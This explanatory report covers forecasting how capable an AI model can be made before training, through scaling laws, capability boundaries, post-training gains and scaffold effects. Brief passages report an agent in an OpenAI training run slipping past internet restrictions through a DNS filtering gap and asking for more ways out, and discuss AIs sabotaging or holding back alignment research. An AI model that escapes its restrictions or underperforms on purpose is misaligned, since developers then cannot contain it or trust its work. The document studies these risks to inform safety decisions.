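# Forecasting how capable an AI model can be made before it is trained

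## What is being forecast, and why before training?

Forecasting an AI model's capability before training means estimating how well a model that has not yet been built could perform. Typically, the forecast is for a developer about to commit a large amount of computing power to a new model. For a decision about safety, the developer needs to estimate how capable the model could become after release, not just how it will score on standard tests in its first week. People go on improving a model's results long after release with better software around it, more computation per task and further training, so a model that looked harmless in its first tests may not stay harmless. Its usefulness can also grow after release, particularly for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

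### The ingredients of a model's performance

Training begins with pre-training, usually the longest phase, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. From enough text, it learns that "she put the kettle on the" probably continues with "stove". Developers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the question "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?", a base model may well produce three more laundry questions, because many web pages continue that way.

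Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. It consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Other organizations can also fine-tune the model much later. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a finished model on two thousand of its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format.

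Two more ingredients leave the trained model unchanged. One is the scaffold (some papers call it a harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built its test agents by wrapping a language model in a program that repeatedly let it choose between using a tool and taking a step of reasoning. A bare model is little help in finding Friday's cheapest train to Leeds, for example, because it has no timetable. A scaffold sends the model's query to a timetable site, feeds back the results and repeats until there is an answer.

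Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. It is often stated as a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model with a small budget might add up the figures on a household's tax return only once, while a larger budget would let it add them up again a different way and check that the totals match.

### Elicitable capability

Elicitation is any effort, short of training a new model, to draw better performance from a model. Prompts, tools, scaffolds, inference compute and fine-tuning all count. A model's elicitable capability is the best performance that a stated elicitation effort can obtain from it. In symbols, for a model M and a fixed set of tasks:

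$$E(M; B, t) = \max_{m \in A(B,t)} S(M, m)$$

Here S(M, m) is the model's expected score under method m, and A(B, t) is the set of methods that exist at date t and fit within the budget B. The elicitation gap is E minus the model's score in the actual test.

Elicitable capability (E) is a definite quantity only for a stated effort, budget and date. Suppose a model scores 40% at release, and 55% with the best existing scaffold and ten times the tokens. The gap is 15 points for that scaffold, budget and month. A year later, someone may write a scaffold that lifts the same model to 65%, which widens the gap to 25 points although the model hasn't changed. A bigger budget or a later date can only add to the available methods, so neither ever lowers E. There is also no natural limit to the budget, since fine-tuning on an unlimited budget eventually amounts to training a new model. *Frontier Lag*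 (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a review of how academic papers test language models, similarly argues that a capability claim based on measured scores is a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation used.

METR (2024) addressed how much effort to state in guidelines published alongside its experiments. It aimed for the capabilities that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would reach, and proposed a way to estimate them without doing all of the work. The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning and the best available tools, then reads the record of each failed attempt and sorts the failures. Some are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A small fix would remove these on almost any task, so the evaluator either makes the fix or counts the attempt as a success. Other failures look real, such as faulty reasoning about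 a hard technical concept. The evaluator tries to fix these on a separate set of practice tasks, and counts any that remain in the final test as failures. A third group falls in between and involves trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task may worsen performance on another. Finally, the evaluator declares that they know of no easy way for another team to do much better. METR called the method informed guesswork, and had not yet run a full evaluation with it at the time.

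Any elicitation effort yields a lower bound on a model's capability, because somebody else might do better, but a risk assessor wants an upper bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound because its experiments used one scaffold and a deliberately simple way of spending tokens. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by contrast, defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on what a model might achieve in use. To get such a bound, a developer hires a red team, a group of testers who stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and argues that the team has more labour and skill than those people.

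That argument can work against a few lone attackers, but it fails against the whole machine-learning research community, which will go on inventing scaffolds and training methods for years. Redwood Research's remedies are to forecast these improvements and to repeat the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation helps only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still react to a bad result. Once the model has left those servers, the developer has only the forecast to rely on.

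### A band with two edges

A capability forecast can guide a decision once somebody says which levels of capability are wanted and which are not. The lower limit comes from the hope of using AI to make AI safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at systems that safely perform the cognitive work of alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product. He argues that if AI labour speeds up the development of stronger systems while safety work depends on slow and scarce human labour, the humans will probably run out of time. He also argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the MVP first and use its help.

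The upper limit comes from risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers forecast the capabilities of future models and avoid building any that their mitigations cannot safely handle. The useful-but-manageable band is the range of capability between the two limits, where a model can do valuable alignment research and people can still contain its risks.

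A forecast can then place a planned model below, inside or above the band. If the model falls below, training it will use the compute and produce little alignment research. If it falls inside, training can go ahead under the safeguards that the upper edge assumes. If it falls above, the developer should shrink the run, wait until its safeguards are better, or not train the model. Because any forecast is uncertain, it should give a probability for each outcome (say 30% below, 50% inside and 20% above), which requires numerical thresholds for both edges.

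Carlsmith gives a reason to think that the band exists. He expects that AIs capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, not least because rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. So there would probably be some period before any loss of control in which somebody had AIs good enough to do that research.

This seems plausible, but the period could be very short. Loss of control is also only one of the dangers that set the upper edge. A model might become an excellent aid to cyberattack or weapons development while it is still a mediocre alignment researcher, and the band would then be empty unless safeguards improved. Even a model capable of the research might not deliver it. Carlsmith himself takes seriously the possibility that power-seeking AIs would sabotage their research or hold back their best work.

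The edges also call for different values of B in the definition of elicitable capability. The lower edge depends on how much work the developer's own staff can get out of the model in the time they have. Carlsmith lists ordinary reasons they might get too little: alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and somebody has to build the scaffolds and interfaces for the task. The upper edge depends on the most that anyone with access could get out of the model, including a thief with a large budget. A model that is too weak to help its developer may therefore still be too dangerous if stolen.

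### Why a test after training can come too late

A powerful model can do harm even if it is never released, so testing it after training and withholding it if the results are bad cannot fully replace forecasting. Somebody may steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may misuse it, or it may act on goals that nobody intended while the company is using it internally. METR observed in January 2025 that the published safety policies of several leading developers centred on testing before public deployment. Regulators take the same approach to cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer.

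Training is also unusually hard to undo. As METR points out, a developer can end misuse through a public service by withdrawing it, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. If the developer stops training, the weights still exist and someone could steal them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes companies running their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattack, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Problems can also arise during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in the company's filtering of domain-name lookups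 to get around internet restrictions and send questions to an outside chatbot. Most of the questions contained clues from the agent's search task, but four asked for further ways to reach the web. A test scheduled for the end of training would have come too late to prevent this.

Forecasting does not replace testing, which METR regards as probably necessary. A forecast will nearly always be less accurate than a good test of the finished model, but it comes while the developer can still decide not to train the model.

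### What a developer knows at the time

When the developer makes the decision, it knows how much compute it plans to use and roughly what the data and design will be. It usually has smaller models built in much the same way with less compute, which it can post-train, scaffold and test at modest cost. It also has the elicitation record of earlier models, meaning their initial scores and the results people later got from them.

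The public part of that record is poor. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited gave an explicit date of evaluation. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. A score that lacks both details is hard to use as evidence of how much elicitation adds, so a developer's own records are probably more useful to it than the literature.

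Before training, the model doesn't exist, so nobody can read through its failures and separate the spurious ones from the real ones, as METR's procedure requires. Forecasters also lack the scaffolds that people will later write for the model, the training techniques they will apply, and the token budgets they will be able to afford once computation is cheaper.

The decision need not be made all at once, though. Pre-training and post-training are separate commitments, and a developer can stop between them, when it has a base model and much more information. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability. It was then holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training. It wanted evidence about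 the models' behaviour and its own safeguards more than a capability score, but a developer forecasting capability can likewise learn from a small run before committing to a large one.

### Logarithmic scales and S-shaped curves

Learning from small runs means drawing a curve through their results and extending it, which usually involves two pieces of mathematics. The first is the logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. Training runs of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are evenly spaced on this scale, although the second step adds ten times as much computation as the first. A doubling always covers about 0.3 of the distance of a tenfold increase. When scores rise in a straight line on such a chart, each further point requires a larger addition of compute than the last. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a score, gaining 15 points requires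 a thousandfold increase.

A straight line cannot describe a percentage for ever, because percentages stop at 0 and 100. Forecasters therefore often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly flat, climbs through a steep middle and flattens again at a ceiling. With compute C on a logarithmic scale, the score is

$$p(C) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - x_0)}}$$

where L is the ceiling, x₀ the position of the midpoint and k the steepness. The curve also appears in reverse. If one plots a model's success rate against the difficulty of tasks, METR expects it to fall from near 1 on the easiest to near 0 on the hardest. A low success rate even on easy tasks suggests that the elicitation has gone wrong.

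On a sigmoid, how much an improvement raises a model's score depends on where the model already is on the curve. With L = 100%, k = 2 and a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP, a new scaffold that helps as much as tripling the training compute would add about 3 points for a model at 10²³ FLOP, about 22 at the midpoint, and about 1 at 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer that tested the scaffold only on its smallest model would therefore underestimate how much it helps a model near the midpoint.

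Extending the curve from its lower end is even harder. The table compares that curve with another that has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint slightly further to the left. Both curves are invented for illustration.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, ceiling 100% | Score, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 88.1% | 46.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 98.2% | 49.5% |

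A developer with small models at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP could hardly tell the two curves apart, given the ordinary noise in test scores. For a planned model at 10²⁶ FLOP, the curves differ by 41 points, enough that they could easily lead to different verdicts. Easier tasks would help because small models score well above zero on them. Serious elicitation of the small models would also help if it works like extra training compute, because it would move them to the part of the curve where the two forecasts differ noticeably.

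## What can a given amount of training compute be expected to yield after post-training?

Developers want to predict how well a large model will perform tasks after post-training, but the easiest quantity to extrapolate from small models is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Many forecasts therefore use training compute to predict the loss, and then use the loss to predict a task score. The first step works very well, but the second is much less reliable, and post-training makes the result even more variable.

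### From compute to loss

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. If a model gives "stove" a probability of 25% and "stove" is the next word, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69. As training compute C grows, the average loss falls along a power law:

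$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is never wholly predictable.

In a well-known example, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted such a curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the forecast. Newer formulas do better than the standard one. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula fitted only to low-compute training runs predicted the loss of 112 high-compute runs with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the standard formula's error.

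The forecast still becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates in compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that any uncertainty about the exponent b widens the forecast's error band with each further tenfold increase in compute. A change in the data or the training method can also alter the curve.

### From loss to a task score

Loss is an average over all text, whereas a test score depends on particular answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. A model gets the mark for a question if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any of the wrong answers offered. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them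 6% and 8%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the right answer, but it scores 0 on the question and the small model scores 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the wrong answers, only 40% of the questions did. Whether the model answered correctly tracked compute even less closely. So a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, which the loss curve does not show.

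*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one research group's results and an irregular one in another's, although both groups used several of the same training datasets. The 39% slightly understates how many tasks are predictable, because it counts only those whose scores follow a straight line once the loss has been suitably transformed. A sudden jump may be the steep part of an S-curve, which a forecaster with enough data could still fit.

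Forecasts on selected tasks have succeeded. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Leaving aside the averaging over problems, it assumed that the pass rate Q obeys

$$-\log Q(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A model that passes 25% of the time would then rise to 50%, 71% and 84% after three successive tenfold increases. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and nearly as good results for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, which seriously limits its use for safety, where the hardest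 tasks are often the ones that matter.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied the same kind of formula to twelve benchmarks, or standard tests. They predicted scores directly from compute, arguing that a two-step forecast compounds the errors of both steps. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any used to fit the formula, their forecasts were off by about 2 points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This is good evidence that task scores can scale predictably under a controlled training recipe. But the team trained all the models itself, excluded scores close to random guessing from the fit, and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten.

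Scores near zero are hard to extrapolate because quite different curves look alike there. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by making hard tests easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models score well above zero. The researchers fitted one S-shaped formula to both compute and the amount of help, then used it to predict a larger model's score with no help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of a 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, with several families of post-trained models included, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

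Hints can therefore strengthen the weak link where somebody has a worked solution or a stronger model to supply them. An open problem in alignment research has no worked solution, but a developer could perhaps use problems that researchers have already solved.

### Learning from other developers' models

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models for a forecast. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), Owen (2024) instead fitted scaling curves to public models from different developers. The drawback is that some developers get more capability than others from the same compute.

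Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by predicting difficult tasks from ordinary benchmark scores. They took 77 base models from 21 families, each family being a set of models built alike at different sizes, and looked for a few combinations of scores that would account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. If S is a model's position on these three measures, the method has two steps:

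$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and θ and ν describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. Every family shares the second equation, so data on models from many developers can help fit it.

The researchers fitted the second equation to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. It worked well even on tasks that others had called "emergent", meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at some scale. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted the newer models' performance accurately.

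However, S comes from testing a finished model. A developer forecasting before training has to estimate S too, using the first equation and a handful of its own smaller models. It should therefore expect less accurate forecasts than Ruan and colleagues obtained with measured values of S.

### The capability boundary

Two teams can post-train the same base model to very different scores, so a forecaster assessing risk needs the upper end of the range, not just a typical score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper end in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing checkpoints (saved versions of models) and more than 2,000 others that they tested themselves. Most of the existing scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download.

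The capability boundary in their paper is the 0.98 quantile of the scores at a given amount of pre-training compute. At that compute, 98% of post-trained models score at or below the boundary and 2% score above it. The leaderboard makes this measurable because many models share a base. In the first three months of 2025 alone, it gained 197 models built on Llama 3 8B, all with the same pre-training compute and a wide spread of scores. The fitted curve is a sigmoid:

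$$q_{0.98}(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the earlier S-curve with a floor y₀ added, so L is now the height of the rise above the floor. β sets the steepness and a sets the position. The constraint β ≥ 0 keeps the curve from falling as compute increases, and y₀ + L ≤ 1 keeps it from exceeding 100%.

Quantile regression fits a curve near the top of the points, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would, by penalizing the two kinds of error unequally. If a model scores r above the curve, the penalty is 0.98r, and if it scores r below, the penalty is only 0.02r. Under-predicting a score is therefore penalized 49 times as heavily as over-predicting it by the same amount. The total penalty is lowest when there are about 49 models below the curve for each one above, which puts about 98% of models below it. This rule is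 known as the pinball loss, and Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version of it.

A curve through the best score at each level of compute would partly reflect the number of attempts, because the best of 200 will usually beat the best of ten even if the base models are equally good. A single odd result could also distort the curve. One fine-tuned version of the small Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a reasoning test on which the next best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why, but they note that isolated results like this can come from leaked test questions or from tuning for the benchmark.

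A developer with one planned model and a few attempts at post-training may not reach the 98th-percentile boundary, so the boundary is an optimistic guide to whether the model will clear the lower edge of the useful-but-manageable band. It is also not a safe maximum for judging whether the model will stay below the upper edge, because one model in fifty exceeds it.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twelve times the compute of Llama 2 7B, the fitted boundaries are as follows.

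| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

### How the boundary held up

To test whether such a curve predicts later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four successive periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. Within each range of compute, they compared the share of new models at or below the curve with the intended 98%. The average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that gave every model the same boundary regardless of compute.

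Compute clearly helps, but a 2.2-point error in the unfavourable direction means that about 4% of models exceed the curve, twice the intended 2%. The sigmoid beat the no-compute baseline by about a fifth on pinball loss, which also counts how far each model is from the curve.

The boundary was stable on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, where the error stayed within 2 points in every backtest. It moved on MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, as newer models exceeded the old curve more often than expected. The old leaderboard curves also lay above nearly all the models that the researchers tested themselves, which were released up to March 2026. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the boundary had risen mainly at high compute, the range nearest to a planned frontier model.

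A second analysis in the same paper estimates the boundary from a model's size and release date instead of its compute. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the MATH Level 5 boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model of that size reaches 10²⁴ FLOP when it trains on about 13 trillion tokens. The compute-based curve puts the boundary for that much compute at only 54%. The two fits are not directly comparable, and newer models of a given size may also have had more pre-training. Even so, anyone who had treated 54% as a lasting limit would have badly underestimated later models.

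Zhang and colleagues recommend refitting the curve when new models begin to exceed it too often. By testing only the most informative models, they recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget. But a refitted curve still reflects only existing methods.

### How much post-training adds to a base model

The gap between a base model and the best post-trained models with the same compute depends heavily on the task. Base models already score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on IFEval and MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole range of compute in their data when they compared each base model with the best version anyone had made from it.

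IFEval is the easiest case to understand, because a base model that answers a question with more questions will fail a test of following instructions however much it knows. Mathematics is harder to explain. Post-training may teach the model to use knowledge it already has in long chains of steps, or it may add skills that the base model lacks, and scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two. The small gap on knowledge tests fits an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

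If a developer tests the base model before post-training, the results will therefore be informative about some abilities and misleading about others. The model's score on a knowledge test will probably be close to its final score. A poor score in mathematics is weak evidence of what the model could do after post-training, and the same may be true of research and hacking, which also take many steps.

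Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute often score lower than base models with less, whereas the post-trained boundary rises much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the boundary draws on many versions of each base model while the raw score draws on only one.

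### Applying the boundary to a frontier model

Zhang and colleagues limited the three backtests to levels of compute that occur in both the earlier and the later period, to avoid extrapolating. But a planned frontier model will typically use more compute than any model in the data, so its developer has to extrapolate. Among the base models that appear at least ten times in any one period of the leaderboard data, the largest has only about 70 billion parameters.

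The backtests also don't establish which curve to extend. The sigmoid had a pinball loss of 0.00493, compared with 0.00492 for a more flexible smooth curve and 0.00500 for a staircase with one fixed value for each range of compute. These losses are practically equal within the range of the data. At higher compute, however, the staircase gives a planned model the same boundary as the largest existing models, while the sigmoid may keep rising for several more factors of ten in compute. The case for using the sigmoid there therefore rests mostly on its plausible shape and on other experiments, such as the thousandfold extrapolation by van Adrichem and colleagues, which predicted the scores of base models and not the best that post-training could achieve.

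Zhang and colleagues fit curves to a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. Scores on a hard subset of GPQA rose clearly with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, showed no such pattern. Perhaps post-training now affects these scores more than pre-training compute does, or the models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Either way, compute alone would have been a poor predictor of a frontier model's performance in mathematics.

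Outsiders can't easily extend this check, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had one. Forecasters without compute figures can extrapolate from release dates, but a developer can't use that to predict what a larger or smaller run would produce. A developer knows its own compute and could privately fit a boundary to its past models, but it would have far fewer post-trained versions of each than the leaderboard does, which makes a 98th percentile hard to estimate.

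The horizontal axis also omits reinforcement learning and inference compute, because it counts only pre-training compute. Two models with equal pre-training compute have the same position on it even if one received a huge amount of reinforcement learning and the other almost none, or if one may write a hundred thousand tokens per question and the other only a thousand. The benchmark scores come from a standard testing procedure, without the tools and scaffolds that people later build.

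Krajewski and colleagues show how a forecast could include one form of inference compute, repeated attempts at the same problem. On HumanEval, they gave each model k attempts per problem and counted a success if any attempt passed. Their formula used both training compute and k, and it predicted the held-out results to within about 3 points on average. Each doubling of k reduced the negative log of the pass rate by a larger proportion in models with more training compute. If other tasks behave similarly, a boundary based on single attempts underestimates what a user can obtain by trying many times, and tests on small models will understate the error for larger ones.

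## Do better scaffolds keep adding capability?

The capability boundary leaves out what a scaffold can add. In 2024, a good scaffold could nearly double a model's score on programming tasks. The strongest models of 2026 gain far less from scaffolds on similar tasks, probably because training now supplies much of what scaffolds used to add. Large gains still occur elsewhere. A forecaster who adds an old scaffold gain to a planned model's expected score may therefore count that gain twice.

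### One run, step by step

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. The model has to resolve each issue by changing the project's code. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple scaffold for this, in which a run goes roughly as follows.

The scaffold sends the model the issue and a description of three tools: a Bash shell for typing commands, a Python shell and a file editor. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for the function that the issue mentions. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model might then open a file, change a line or run some tests. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit of 50 messages or 2 million tokens. If the conversation grows longer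 than the model can read at once, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions. The benchmark's tests then determine whether the change works.

Researchers call this kind of loop ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Other scaffolds add steps to it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two scaffolds, including one called Triframe, with commercial ones. Before every action, Triframe makes an extra call to the model for strategic advice. It then makes several parallel calls to get proposed actions and further calls to compare them, and carries out only the best-rated one.

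### How large the gap was

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues, who made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, explain that the leading scaffolds typically gave a model more tools or more inference compute. These scaffolds also often built in knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

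This 29-point gap is between one plain scaffold and the best of many teams' entries. METR's 2024 experiments are a better guide to what a single team can add on tasks it has not practised on. METR tested on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, web research and estimation, and used none of them during scaffold development.

METR first held the scaffold fixed and compared the GPT-4 base model with the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 30%. METR then held the model fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Together, these changes added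 only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Both figures are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so some of the 26 points may reflect poor prompts. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, and a team with access to the weights might have added more than 8 points. Two public agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's most basic scaffold with the same model, so a scaffold can also easily lower a score.

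### Recent models in a minimal scaffold

The SWE-bench team compares models directly by running them in mini-SWE-agent, a ReAct loop written in about 100 lines of Python, with a Bash shell as its only tool. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in this scaffold and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports scores in the same scaffold of 78.2% for Opus 4.6, 82.0% for 4.7, 88.6% for 4.8 and 97.0% for Opus 5. These Opus models do far better in this simple loop than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its best published scaffold.

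Richer scaffolds now add little on this benchmark. The survey reports that Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold, less than a point above its score in the minimal one. In Vals AI's tests, commercial scaffolds scored lower than mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, while Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But the commercial scaffolds finished in about a quarter of the time and cost half as much or less per task. So using the minimal scaffold lowers scores little, if at all, but it might not outscore the commercial ones at equal cost.

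A benchmark this close to its maximum can also understate a scaffold's value, since nothing can add more than 3 points to a score of 97%. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores have saturated. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, where each request starts from the code left by the previous ones. None of three richer scaffolds, including Codex, raised any model's first-attempt success rate. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests that it was supposed to keep passing in 36–62% of the chains under the richer scaffolds, compared with 26% under mini-SWE-agent.

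METR compared scaffolds by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, then repeatedly resampled the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

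The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 did not identify its solution as poor until the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argued that much of the practical progress of 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR was underestimating the best systems by leaving them out. The post corrected the second claim after a reader pointed out METR's tests. But its complaint that METR's confidence intervals are wide still holds, and this comparison could easily have missed a moderate gain. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better. METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon,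 but even a smaller increase could matter to a safety forecast.

### Large differences on a test of general assistance

Developers have put much of their effort into programming tasks, so the small gains there may not be typical. Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model took separate roles to divide up the task, carry out the parts and review progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out in a fresh conversation. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions in every scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold.

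| Model | Gap on Level 1 (easier) | Gap on Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with separate roles.

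The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. A software fault crashed many of the Claude runs, and the table leaves those out. Counting them as failures halves the Opus gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and both clearly beat ReAct with Opus on Level 2, so the tools may explain much of the difference. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, and a model that can plan at length before acting may have less need for a scaffold that makes it plan.

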